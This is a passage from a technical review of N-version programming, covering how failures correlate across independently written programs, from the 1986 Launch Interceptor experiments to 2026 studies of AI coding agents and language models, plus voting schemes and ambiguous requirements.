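*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes a set of twenty programs in which testers found 61 distinct faults, seven of them similar across versions. Most of the seven were trivial and easy to detect, though some appeared in as many as 14 programs. The two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification.

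Better management of the specification helped. In a flight-control experiment that Michael Lyu and Yutao He published in 1993, the coordinator sent every correction to all the teams and checked that they had acted on it. No specification faults remained after acceptance testing. Seven of the 12 versions were free of faults after a first round of acceptance tests and 11 after a second, so heavier testing can do more than Knight and Leveson's reply suggested. But the teams get a correction only if somebody notices the problem. Bishop warns that if the requirement is wrong, diverse programs may conform very well to the wrong specification.

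### Whether several versions are still worth having

Correlated failures reduce the benefit of voting but don't eliminate it. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several ordinary versions running in parallel are significantly more reliable than the best single version achievable, and that they pay for themselves in the long run, especially where failure is expensive. This argument doesn't require the versions to fail independently, only that voting reduce failures by more than putting the same effort into one program would.

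The 1986 data support the first half of that argument. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a majority vote among three of the 27 versions would fail about 19 times less often, on average, than a single version. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, a 2009 blog post, accepts some improvement but argues that even small probabilities of correlated faults make the gain too small to be cost-effective compared with other ways of tolerating faults.

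Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as individual versions improved. Littlewood and colleagues tested this by removing the worst versions from the 1986 set one at a time, to imitate a better development process. The advantage fell from 19 times to 7 times with four versions removed, then rose unevenly to 92 times with fifteen removed.

Littlewood and colleagues found a different pattern in the NASA versions when they compared six operating conditions, defined by how many sensors had failed. Voting helped least, by a factor of about two, in the condition where single versions were most reliable. It helped most, by a factor of 64, in a condition where single versions failed about 170 times as often. They acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but because the two results conflicted, they rejected the claim that several versions are always the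 better investment. To judge whether they are, developers would have to measure how strongly the failures depend on one another, then predict how that dependence changes as the versions improve.

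## The same specification given to AI coding agents

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues gave coding agents the Launch Interceptor specification that 27 students had used four decades earlier, and tested the resulting programs in much the same way. More than half of the agents' finished programs gave no wrong answers in a million tests. Most of the others failed on exactly the same inputs, even when different agents had written them in different programming languages.

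### Sixty-nine attempts

The experiment paired five harnesses with a range of language models, making 23 combinations. Each combination wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts in total. As in 1986, a version had to pass 200 acceptance tests to enter the main experiment, and 48 did.

| Harness | Attempts | Versions admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Code | 15 | 13 |
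| Codex | 15 | 11 |
| OpenCode | 18 | 10 |
| Gemini CLI | 15 | 8 |

Of the 21 rejected attempts, 12 didn't produce the required program, five crashed immediately and only four gave a wrong answer. Derek Jones notes in *Reliability via N-version programming?* that the agents had no chance to repair a rejected program.

Two hundred tests are unlikely to catch rare faults. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 tests drawn at random from the same inputs.

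### Eighteen versions that fail together

Of the 48 admitted versions, 27 never failed. The versions averaged 387.44 failures in a million tests, but one version had 10,469, more than half of the total. Two or more versions failed on 429 of the tests, compared with an expected 115.36 if versions with the same failure rates had failed independently. The z-statistic was 29.20, so chance is not a credible explanation for the difference.

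The observed count is 3.7 times the prediction, compared with ten times for the students' programs. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because the one very poor version inflates the prediction here. Without that version, the prediction drops to about 31 while the observed count stays at 429, so the ratio rises to about 14. Nearly all the coincident failures also involved far more than two versions, which the count doesn't reflect.

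In 121 of the 210 pairs where both versions failed at least once, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs (correlation φ = 1). Of those 121 pairs, 87 had versions from different harnesses and 81 had versions in different languages.

Ron and colleagues report ranges and correlations instead of a count for every version. The breakdown below is a reconstruction that reproduces their published figures, including the number of coincident failures predicted for each language. The entries 435 and 969 could be off by one or two.

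| Failures in a million tests | Pascal versions | Python versions | Rust versions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 11 | 9 | 27 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 419 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 435 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 969 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10,469 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sixteen versions with 419 failures all fail on the same 419 inputs, forming 120 matching pairs. The two versions with ten failures form the 121st. The versions with 969 and 10,469 failures also fail on all 419 inputs, so eighteen versions share these failures. The eighteen include versions from every harness except Codex. Adding the ten inputs on which the other matching pair fails gives the 429 coincident failures.

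In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the difficulty function is about 0.375 (18/48) on those 419 inputs and close to zero almost everywhere else. The students' programs did not share failures this neatly across so many programs. At most eight of the 27 failed on any one test.

### The wrong circle

Ron and colleagues read the faulty programs and found that the failures were concentrated in two of the specification's 15 conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Both conditions apply to sets of three radar points separated by fixed gaps in the input list. Condition 9 is true if at least one such set cannot fit within or on a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 also requires that at least one set *can* fit in a circle of another given radius.

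To decide whether three points fit, a program needs the smallest circle that encloses them. Many versions instead computed the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three points. The two circles are the same unless the points form a triangle with an angle above 90 degrees, in which case they can be very different.

Take the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), and suppose the permitted radius is 6.

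1. The smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter. Its centre is (5, 0) and its radius is 5. The third point is only 1 unit from the centre, so it lies well inside.
2. Since 5 is less than 6, the three points fit, and this set gives no reason to make condition 9 true.
3. The circumcircle has to pass through the third point as well. Its centre is (5, −12), which is 13 units from each of the three points, so its radius is 13.
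4. A version that uses the circumcircle compares 13 with 6 and concludes that the points don't fit. It makes condition 9 true when it may be false.

Any permitted radius from 5 to just below 13 produces the same mistake. Moving the third point down to (5, 0.1) leaves the smallest enclosing circle's radius at 5 but increases the circumcircle's radius to about 125.

Ron and colleagues give an example from a Pascal version that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in Claude Code. The program first checks that no two points are further apart than the diameter of the permitted circle. The diameter is 12 and the two furthest points are 10 apart, so the points pass. This check is part of a correct method, but the program then computes the circumcircle and rejects the points anyway.

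Flat triangles are common, but the mistake shows up on few inputs, partly because of the error masking that Bishop described. Condition 9 is true regardless of the mistake if some other set of three points really doesn't fit in the circle.

This diagnosis doesn't fully explain why the Rust versions failed only on conditions 9 and 14. Condition 2 applies the same test to three *consecutive* points, so a program that used the same circle routine for all three conditions should be at risk there too. Masking may explain some of the difference, because with 100 points a program checks 98 sets of three for condition 2, but may check only one for condition 9 if the gaps are large. Still, masking seems unlikely to hide every such failure in a million tests. Any advice on how to prevent the mistake depends on the diagnosis, but the overlap between the eighteen versions doesn't, because it was observed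 in their outputs.

This fault looks more like a coding mistake in a hard piece of geometry than the result of a weakness in the specification, which is where Ron and colleagues trace the shared faults. Brilliant and colleagues saw the students' equivalent errors as coding mistakes too. Knight and Leveson wrote that the points "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of the given radius, which does not require the circle to pass through the points. A sentence warning about flat triangles might still have prevented the fault.

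### Two permitted angles

The specification is more at fault for failures on conditions 3 and 10, which concern angles. Three points form an angle at the middle point, and each condition is true if some angle is less than π − ε or greater than π + ε, where π radians is a straight line and ε is a tolerance supplied with the input.

An angle that measures α on the inside measures 2π − α on the outside. According to Knight and Leveson's glossary, either measurement can be used. This is true in exact arithmetic, because α is less than π − ε exactly when 2π − α is greater than π + ε.

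But the specification also requires programs to compare numbers using REALCOMPARE, a supplied function that checks only the six most significant digits. Suppose ε is 3 and α is 0.141591.

- Measured on the inside, the program compares 0.141591 with π − 3, which is 0.141593 to six digits. The sixth digit differs, so the angle is smaller and the condition is true.
- Measured on the outside, it compares 6.1415943 with π + 3, which is 6.1415927. Both are 6.14159 to six digits, so REALCOMPARE treats them as equal and the condition is false.

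The two permitted methods therefore give different answers. The oracle measures on the inside, while versions from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview measured on the outside. Ron and colleagues counted these disagreements as failures.

It is hard to call these versions wrong when they did something the specification allows. The oracle settles a question that the specification leaves open, as a test suite for the dose limiter would if it counted the four hours from the start of a dose. Only ten coincident failures fall outside the 419 inputs, so even if all ten came from the angle conditions, removing them would change the main result very little.

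The remedies also differ. Someone has to decide which measurement counts for the angles and write it down. The text already determines the answer for the circles, so adding flat triangles to the tests is more useful there.

### Faults that the versions did not share

Other faults were more ordinary. One was a wrong formula for the circumcircle's radius in condition 2. Another was measuring the distance from a point to a line segment in condition 7, which requires the distance to an infinite line. Some code for conditions 8, 12 and 13 also failed to check for fewer than three points, in which case the specification says these conditions are not met.

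Those missing checks are the closest the experiment comes to a missing safeguard, and they may explain why the worst version failed so often. Apart from the 419 shared failures, that version failed on 10,050 inputs. If the test generator chose the number of points evenly from 2 to 100, about 10,101 of the million inputs would have had only two points. Because the two figures are so close, this version may have mishandled two-point inputs, although Ron and colleagues don't say so.

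No other version failed on those 10,050 inputs, so a vote would have corrected every failure. This is mildly encouraging about omissions, but it comes from one program and concerns a check that the specification states outright.

### What voting achieved

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions and counted a failure whenever at least two members failed on the same input. The average fell from 387.44 failures for a single version to 130.99 for a triple. Of the triples, 11,844 (68.48%) never failed, compared with 56.25% of single versions. No triple failed on more than 419 inputs, whereas the worst single version failed on 10,469.

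They take this as clear evidence for N-version programming with coding agents. The improvement is real but smaller than for the students' programs, about threefold compared with about 19-fold. If the agents' versions had failed independently, the average triple would have failed about 0.3 times in a million tests, not 131.

One group of shared failures explains nearly all of the rest. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. A triple fails on the 419 inputs if it contains two of the eighteen affected versions and one of the other thirty, or three of the eighteen:

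C(18, 2) × 30 + C(18, 3) = 153 × 30 + 816 = 5,406 triples

Spread over all the triples, their failures come to

5,406 × 419 / 17,296 = 130.96

The reported average is 130.99. The remaining 0.03 comes from the two versions that share ten failures, which appear together in 46 triples. Subtracting the 5,406 and these 46 from 17,296 leaves 11,844, the number of triples that never failed. Voting removed every failure unique to one version, so the only failures left were shared ones.

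Much of the improvement also depends on one version that failed 10,469 times. Without it, a single version would average about 173 failures and a triple about 123, a reduction of only 29%. Voting among agents therefore protected well against picking a terrible version but was a rather poor way to improve on a typical one.

Larger groups would not help much. With five versions instead of three, the share of groups that fail on the 419 inputs would drop from 31% to 27%. All 48 versions voting together would get those inputs right by 30 votes to 18, but a somewhat more common mistake would outvote the correct answer.

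A developer who compares versions before release, instead of letting them vote in service, would do better. The next table sorts the triples by how many of the eighteen affected versions they contain. It assumes that these versions all give the same wrong output on each of the 419 inputs, which is likely if they all make the same mistake on a yes-or-no condition.

| Affected versions in the triple | Number of triples | Result on the 419 inputs |
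|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,060 | All three versions are right |
| 1 | 7,830 | The vote is right and the versions disagree |
| 2 | 4,590 | The vote is wrong and the versions disagree |
| 3 | 816 | The vote is wrong and the versions agree |

Among triples with at least one affected version, the vote gives the right answer 59% of the time. The versions disagree in 94% of those triples, so a person who investigated every disagreement would nearly always have a chance to find the mistake. But someone must first run one of the 419 inputs. It takes about 7,150 random tests to have a 95% chance of hitting one, far more than the 200 acceptance tests. A tester who thought of flat triangles could find one much sooner.

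### How far the result carries

Ron and colleagues used one specification, and it differs from a typical safety specification. As in 1986, neither of the dose limiter's two omissions could count as an error under the specification's instructions, so the experiment can't show whether agents forget the same unwritten safeguards. The specification is also unusually helpful, with worked examples of both matrix calculations and even a rule for which quadrant a point on an axis belongs to. A vaguer document would probably leave more room for agents to interpret it differently from one another, and perhaps to share a misreading.

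The failure counts don't measure danger either. Only one of a version's 241 outputs is the decision whether to launch, and an error in condition 9 might not change that decision, for example if the input marks the condition as irrelevant to that launch. The published totals don't separate wrong launch decisions from wrong intermediate results.

The models may also have seen the task before, because language models learn from public code and this specification has been in circulation for decades. KTH's *Assignment #1* (2022) set the same program as coursework at a Swedish university and required student groups to use GitHub or a similar platform. daDevBoat's *Decide* is a five-student group's published Java solution, written from an edition of the specification that Monperrus helped adapt. Other groups' solutions are public too.

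Prior exposure could distort the results in either direction. Correct solutions in the training data might have made the agents more reliable than they would be on a new specification. If public solutions contain the circle mistake, several models might also have learned it from them, which would make the overlap larger than usual. Searching those solutions for the mistake would be an easy way to find out which is more plausible, but testing the agents on a new specification of similar difficulty would be better.

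The only substantive published response appears to be Jones's blog post of 21 June 2026, and nobody seems to have replicated the experiment by December. Jones recalculated the coincident failures for each language and got between 424 and 426. Ron and colleagues reported 419, but the conclusion is the same. He saw no significant difference between the three languages. He also doubted that the agents' low error rates made them more reliable than people, because later experiments with people had much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment. Most of the Hong Kong programs never failed in their final tests, which supports his point.

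The choice of agent may matter more than the overlap suggests. Ron and colleagues conclude that changing the agent or the language does not provide enough diversity to remove the correlation, which is right for the population as a whole. But all 11 admitted Codex versions were free of failures, and any triple containing two of them would have been too. If the 27 flawless versions had been distributed at random among the 48, the chance that a particular set of 11 would all be flawless would have been about 1 in 1,700. That figure overstates the evidence, because the 11 came from at most five models and the pattern was noticed only after the results were known. Still, the result makes it doubtful that every agent is equally prone to the circle mistake.

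The experiment can't settle this, because each combination of harness, model and language wrote only one program. Some models may make the mistake every time and others never, in which case choosing models carefully would help a great deal. Or most models may make it only on some attempts, in which case running the same agent again would be about as useful as running a different one. Ten runs of each combination would distinguish these possibilities and would not cost much, at least for a program this small. In October 2026, Sion and April still considered it an open question whether separating the agents' contexts is enough to avoid shared misunderstandings or whether the models must differ too. By then, Nogueira and colleagues had compared models on many problems instead of one.

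## Whether different models, languages or prompts make failures differ

Nogueira and colleagues had each of twelve models write many programs for each of 224 problems, so they could compare programs from the same model as well as programs from different models. Changing the model made failures noticeably less alike. Changing the language helped a little, and changing the prompt style made almost no difference.

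### Twelve models and 224 problems

The problems came from a collection of 1,651 programming-contest tasks. Nogueira and colleagues removed 824 that were too hard for the models, 342 that were too easy, 255 whose solutions were too short and six with more than one valid answer. For each remaining problem, every model wrote five programs in each of five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust) under each of three styles of prompt: a plain instruction, a request for step-by-step reasoning and a request for an unconventional solution. That makes 900 programs per problem. The models answered a single prompt and couldn't run their code, so they were not coding agents.

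Three simple admission tests removed 40.8% of the programs. Another 40.2% passed every test, and the remaining 19.0% had at least one fault that the admission tests had missed. The comparison of failures uses only these faulty programs, because a program that never fails can't share a failure with another program.

On ordinary tests, 65.9% of the pairs of faulty programs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts, compared with 71.8% on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. The average overlap score Z was also higher on edge cases (3.39 versus 2.04), but mostly because each problem had about 21 edge cases and only ten ordinary tests. Converted to the correlation φ, the averages are roughly 0.7 for ordinary tests and 0.8 for edge cases, so failures overlap heavily on both and perhaps slightly more on edge cases.

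Pairs of programs from the same model had a Z about 0.36 higher than pairs from different models on ordinary tests, and 0.78 higher on edge cases. The difference for prompting style was 0.03, so asking a model for an unconventional solution did little to change where its programs failed. The difference for language was in between. For example, two Python programs averaged 2.34, while a Python program and a Java program averaged 1.88.

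### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

A low failure rate after a vote can mean that the versions fail independently, or simply that they were good to begin with. Nogueira and colleagues separate the two with a measure called redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain possible under independence that voting actually achieves. For a set of three or five versions, the calculation has four steps:

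1. Let m be the share of the versions that pass every test on their own.
2. Let V be 1 if the majority vote passes every test, and 0 otherwise. The actual gain is V − m.
3. Let R be the chance that the vote would pass every test if each version kept its own failure rate but failed independently. The possible gain is R − m.
4. Add up both gains over many sets and divide:

effectiveness = Σ(V − m) / Σ(R − m)

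Suppose three versions each fail 3 of 30 tests. None is flawless, so m is 0. If they failed independently, a majority would pass a given test with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, and all 30 tests with probability 0.972³⁰, or about 0.43. If the vote passed every test in 18 out of 100 such sets, the effectiveness would be 0.18 / 0.43, or about 0.42.

Overall, effectiveness was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five, so the two extra versions added almost nothing. The table shows the results when the versions shared a model, a language or a prompting style.

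| Shared feature | Three versions, same | Three versions, mixed | Five versions, same | Five versions, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting style | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Each of the twelve models scored higher when its programs were combined with other models' programs than with more of its own. Running one agent several times is therefore a poor substitute for running agents that use different models.

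The 0.43 average somewhat overstates how much failures differ, because it includes sets in which two of three versions are flawless. Those two outvote the third wherever it fails, so the set achieves all of its possible gain. Among sets where most versions have faults, voting must achieve less than 43% of the possible gain on average.

Average reliability, the share of sets that pass every test, rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for sets of three and 0.91 for sets of five. The 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the counts above, which imply that 68% of the admitted programs (40.2 out of 59.2) were flawless, so the comparisons between groups are probably more dependable than the absolute levels. Same-model sets of three had a higher reliability (0.92) than mixed ones (0.90). Nogueira and colleagues attribute this to strong models, which pass the admission tests more often and so contribute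 more of the same-model sets.

No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS, an openly available model from OpenAI, reached 0.98 alone, and the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Nogueira and colleagues attribute this to correlated failures. GPT-4.1-mini's weaker performance must also contribute, because including it lowers the average score of the models voting. A developer with one clearly superior model may gain nothing by adding weaker ones to the vote.

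Repeated runs of one model can also agree on a wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers to hard science questions that 53 people had collected by asking the same models each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 answered more consistently than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, but no more accurately. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The questions were multiple-choice, so the percentage doesn't carry over to code, but the result is a good reason not to treat ten matching runs of one agent as ten independent opinions.

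### Different failures with the same cause

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems. In one problem, a program had to decide whether values on a grid were connected, based on their arrangement. The 34 faulty programs they examined for this problem failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring the layout. Half of the 34 came from two small models.

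Other problems produced identical failures. In one, many programs repeated an operation step by step instead of using a direct formula, so they ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none of them.

These cases affect a vote differently. Programs that share a mistake but fail on different inputs can still correct one another, as the four programs with the cosine mistake mostly could in 1986. A program that runs out of time gives no answer, which is easier to notice than a wrong one. The fifteen problems can't show how common each pattern is, because Nogueira and colleagues chose most of them for their unusually high or low overlap.

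Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independent failures, because a real project would add ambiguity that several models could misread. That is plausible but untested. Ambiguity can also make builders differ, as it did in the PODS reactor experiment, where most specification faults appeared in only one of the three versions. Nogueira and colleagues also removed half of the original problems as too hard, and those are the problems where the largest number of programs would have failed together.

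### When every model fails

A company with five matching programs wants to know how often all five are wrong. Comparisons of pairs can't answer that. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a small example with three models. Each is wrong on half of the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter, exactly as independence predicts. Two quite different situations fit these numbers:

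- On a quarter of the questions all three models are wrong, and on the rest exactly one is wrong.
- On a quarter of the questions all three are right, and on the rest exactly two are wrong.

Every pairwise correlation is zero in both cases, but all three are wrong together on 25% of questions in one case and never in the other.

Chen therefore measured directly how often every model fails the same problem. In the coding part of the study, 18 models each wrote programs for 63 hard contest problems. The average model solved 45% of them, and the average correlation between two models' failures was a mild 0.27. Yet all 18 failed on five problems, or 7.9%. If the models had failed independently, all 18 would have failed on fewer than one problem in 40,000. A standard statistical model that allows for pairwise correlation predicted only about a third of the observed rate.

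Five problems are a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%. The result also doesn't show that the 18 programs contained the same mistake. But the best model failed on 11 of the 63 problems, and on almost half of those, none of the 17 other models wrote a correct program either.

Sometimes every model fails because the task is flawed. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) examines 114 benchmark tasks that language models consistently failed. It attributes the failures to models mistaking the task for a different problem, writing incomplete algorithms and mishandling edge cases, among other causes. Some tasks were so ambiguous that failing them didn't necessarily show a weakness in the model. The same doubt applied to the launch program's two permitted angles.

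### Refusing if either version refuses

The pump could run two dose limiters and deliver a dose only if both accept it, rather than follow a majority vote. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two arrangement, because one working limiter is enough to prevent an overdose. An overdose gets through only if both limiters fail on the same request.

Requiring both versions to approve a dose causes more false refusals, because either one can block a legitimate dose. Suppose the versions err independently, and each wrongly accepts 1% of dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 1% of safe ones.

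| Rule | Dangerous requests accepted | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 1% | 1% |
| Majority of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Refuse if either of two refuses | 0.01% | 1.99% |

If the two versions always erred on the same requests, both figures for the last rule would return to 1%, so the rule would add no protection and cause no extra false refusals.

Two false refusals in a hundred may be acceptable if the pump alerts a nurse who can check the dose within a minute, since the delay is then mostly an inconvenience. But if nobody responds, a patient who needs the drug goes without it. Frequent false alarms can also lead staff to bypass the gate.

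The rule suits omissions better than a majority vote does, because only one version has to contain the missing check. Suppose each of five versions independently has a 50% chance of omitting the check for negative doses. A majority will have the check 50% of the time, but at least one version will have it 97% of the time. If the chance of omission is 98%, at least one version will have the check about 10% of the time, and a majority will have it about 0.008% of the time.

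But when every version lacks the check, none refuses the request for −5 units, and the pump passes it on under either rule. Both rules also fail when both versions share a misreading that makes them too permissive. In the launch experiment, 14% of randomly chosen pairs of versions would both fail on the 419 shared inputs. That is lower than the 31% of randomly chosen groups of three in which a majority would fail, but it is still substantial.

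A misreading in the cautious direction causes the opposite problem. If the doctors meant the four hours to run from the start of a dose, a single version that counts from the end delays every patient by half an hour. Each version added to such a gate brings its builder's unnecessary restrictions along with the safeguards.

### Pairing AI programs with human ones

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, measured how often both programs in a pair fail. They used three small mathematical tasks from an online programming contest, for which thousands of people had submitted programs before language models were common. They asked 14 models for a total of 24,800 programs per task, in C, C++, Java and Pascal, and kept any that passed at least one test.

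Their improvement ratio is the average failure rate of a single program divided by the rate at which both programs in a pair fail. If two programs fail independently, each with probability p, the ratio is 1/p. Almeida and colleagues also removed the least reliable programs step by step to see how the ratio changed as the average failure rate fell. The table gives two of their results. In Factovisors, a program must determine whether one number divides the factorial of another, and in 3n+1 it must find the longest of certain number sequences.

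| Task and average failure rate | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |

On this evidence, a human program and an AI program complement each other better than two programs of the same kind. The mixed pair fails almost independently on 3n+1, but on Factovisors the two programs fail together about 250 times as often as independence predicts, even though they are the best pairing for that problem.

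The size of the advantage is less certain than the ratios suggest. On the third task, Factors and Factorials, Almeida and colleagues report a ratio of 2,093 for human programs and 1,206 for AI programs at a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000. Their tables list 2,091 flawless human programs and 1,205 flawless AI programs. Adding two faulty human programs and one faulty AI program, each failing a single test, would give the reported ratios if a program could be paired with itself. A program always fails together with itself, so the ratio for two programs from one pool can never exceed the number of programs in the pool, and on this task the ratio mostly reflected that number.

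Mixed pairs have no such ceiling, because the two pools share no programs. This matters for Factovisors, which had only 547 flawless human programs. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, at most 28 faulty ones could have remained alongside them. Without the self-pairings, the human ratio rises from 212 to about 340, while the mixed ratio stays at 407. The mixed pair is then about 20% better than two human programs, rather than almost twice as good. The AI ratio hardly changes, because that pool was ten times larger.

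On the 3n+1 problem, pairing human programs with those of openly available models gave another extreme ratio, more than 2.9 million. Almeida and colleagues call it deceptive because the human program accounted for nearly all of the pair's reliability.

#### A check that many programmers left out

The 3n+1 task contains something close to a missing safeguard. The program takes two whole numbers, i and j, and examines every number between them. Almeida and colleagues tested every pair with i from 1 to 100 and j from 1 to 50, for a total of 5,000 tests. On 3,725 of these tests, human programs failed about 43% of the time, and programs from commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time.

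Those 3,725 difficult tests are almost certainly the ones where i is larger than j. Almeida and colleagues don't say what the tests have in common, but the count matches. For each j there are 100 − j larger values of i, and adding these up for j from 1 to 50 gives exactly 3,725. A program that counts upwards from i to j finds nothing to examine in these tests, unless its author thought to swap the two numbers.

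Programs from the openly available models also often failed 3,725 tests, presumably the same ones. A gate that combined a human program with one of these would often lack the check in both halves, whereas a program from a commercial model would usually include it. This is encouraging evidence that different builders don't always forget the same thing. But the task and discussions of it have been online for many years, so the commercial models may have learned about this check from them, which they couldn't do for a new pump.

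The reverse happened on Factors and Factorials, where programs from commercial models failed more than 20% of the time on 98 of the 99 tests, although people found most of the tests only moderately difficult. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models got details such as the exact output format wrong. If so, many models misread the problem in the same way, while relatively few people did.

#### Languages and randomness

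Two AI programs for 3n+1, one in C++ and one in Java, had an improvement ratio of 44,378 at a failure rate of 1 in 20,000. That is more than twice what independence predicts, so the programs tended to fail on different inputs. On Factovisors, the same pair of languages had a ratio of only 349 at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, compared with 817 for human programs. Because these two results differ so much, the modest effect of language across Nogueira and colleagues' 224 problems is a better guide for a new project.

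Almeida and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At the highest temperature, one AI program failed 3.5 times as often as two failed together on 3n+1, and 4.7 times as often on Factovisors. These were the largest gains at any temperature, but fewer programs worked. For Factovisors, the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 at the lowest temperature to 1,964 at the highest. Temperature made no difference to pairs of one AI program and one human program, whose ratio of single to joint failures on Factovisors stayed at about 15.

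### Are stronger models more alike or less?

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, even if different companies made them. This matters because developers will want to build safety software with the strongest models they can get.

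One of Kim and colleagues' datasets covers 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Their regression implies that this rate rises with accuracy, from about 52% for two models that are each one standard deviation below average to about 74% for two that are each one standard deviation above. Having the same maker added only about two percentage points.

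Much of the conflict arises because the two studies measure different things. Nogueira and colleagues measure whether two programs fail on the same tests. Kim and colleagues look only at questions that both models got wrong and measure how often the wrong answers match. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on the same 300 of 1,000 questions and give the same wrong answer on 150 of them. Two strong models are both wrong on only 50 and give the same wrong answer on 35. The strong models' wrong answers match more often (70% versus 50%), but the strong models are both wrong on far fewer questions.

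The questions that remain difficult for strong models may also be unusual. Some have a particularly tempting wrong option. Others may have a mistake in the answer key, in which case accurate models will agree on the right answer and be scored as sharing an error.

Nogueira and colleagues' result is also narrower than it appears. Their least correlated pair was GPT-OSS, which produced flawless programs in 80.0% of attempts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did so in 44.6%. Z tends to be low for pairs this unequal. For example, if one program fails one of ten tests and another fails that test and four more, Z is only 1, whereas it is 3 if both fail the same five. When Nogueira and colleagues combined two strong models, redundancy effectiveness was only moderate. They have good evidence that weak models share simple faults, such as the slow method that the strongest models avoided, but much less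 evidence that two strong models fail differently from each other.

The type of task matters too. Chen compared models' multiple-choice and written answers to the same 79 science questions. When models could choose from a list of options, there was practically no question that all of them got wrong. When 18 models had to write their own answers, all 18 were wrong on 10 questions. Only 11 models took part in both formats, so part of the difference may come from the choice of models, but the average accuracy of those 11 also fell, from 66% with multiple choice to 51% with written answers. A list of options lets models guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests can hide failures that models would share in open-ended work such as programming. The comparison doesn't show whether stronger models are more alike, but it is a good reason not to apply Kim and colleagues' percentages directly to code.

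Tieman and Markou tried to predict which models share wrong answers. They used 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured the patterns each pair of models had in common by how much better their texts compressed together than separately. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, models whose texts had less in common tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. The correlation between difference in text and shared wrong answers was negative on all ten but weak, averaging −0.216.

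Equally accurate models therefore differ in how much their errors overlap, and developers may be able to choose a more varied set without knowing how the models were trained. But the study can't settle the dispute over stronger models, because it holds accuracy constant instead of measuring its effect. Its score also combines how often both models are wrong with how often their wrong answers match, and Tieman and Markou acknowledge that these need separating. None of their benchmarks involved writing code.

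The age of the models is the hardest explanation to test. Kim and colleagues' data include models from the Llama 3 generation, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models available at the time. Chen's 67 models are newer and include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. He writes that the strongest models increasingly fail together, but the tests of shared failure compare models at a single time, so they can't establish a trend. Ding's exploratory check weakly suggests the opposite. It found that two smaller Claude models shared wrong answers with GPT models more often than chance predicts, but did not find this for the largest Claude model.

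For the dose limiter, which can only accept or refuse, the important measure is how often strong models fail on the same requests. To measure this, researchers would have to give several equally strong models the same coding tasks, run each model many times, and record the failed tests and the wrong outputs.

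## When a requirement can be read in more than one way

Most real requirements are less precisely worded than the contest problems that Nogueira and colleagues used. As with the dose limiter's four-hour rule, comparing agents reveals an unclear sentence when they read it differently but not when they misread it in the same way. Both happen often, so agreement between agents is weak evidence that a requirement was clear.

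### Three kinds of unclear requirement

An ambiguous requirement has wording with more than one meaning. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, give the example of a function that must "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, a programmer could drop every number that repeats, or keep one copy of each:

```python
[x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]   # [1, 3, 5]
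list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))                    # [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]
```

A requirement can be ambiguous because one of its words has two meanings, as when "pattern" could mean a literal piece of text or a search expression. The grammar can also be ambiguous, for example when "it" could refer to either of two lists.

An incomplete requirement leaves out something that the program has to decide. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, uses a request for a function that computes the volume of a sphere from its radius. The request leaves open what should happen if the radius is negative:

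```python
def volume_sphere(r):
    return 4 / 3 * math.pi * r ** 3      # volume_sphere(-2) returns -33.51

def volume_sphere(r):
    if r < 0:
        raise ValueError("negative radius")
    return 4 / 3 * math.pi * r ** 3      # volume_sphere(-2) stops with an error
```

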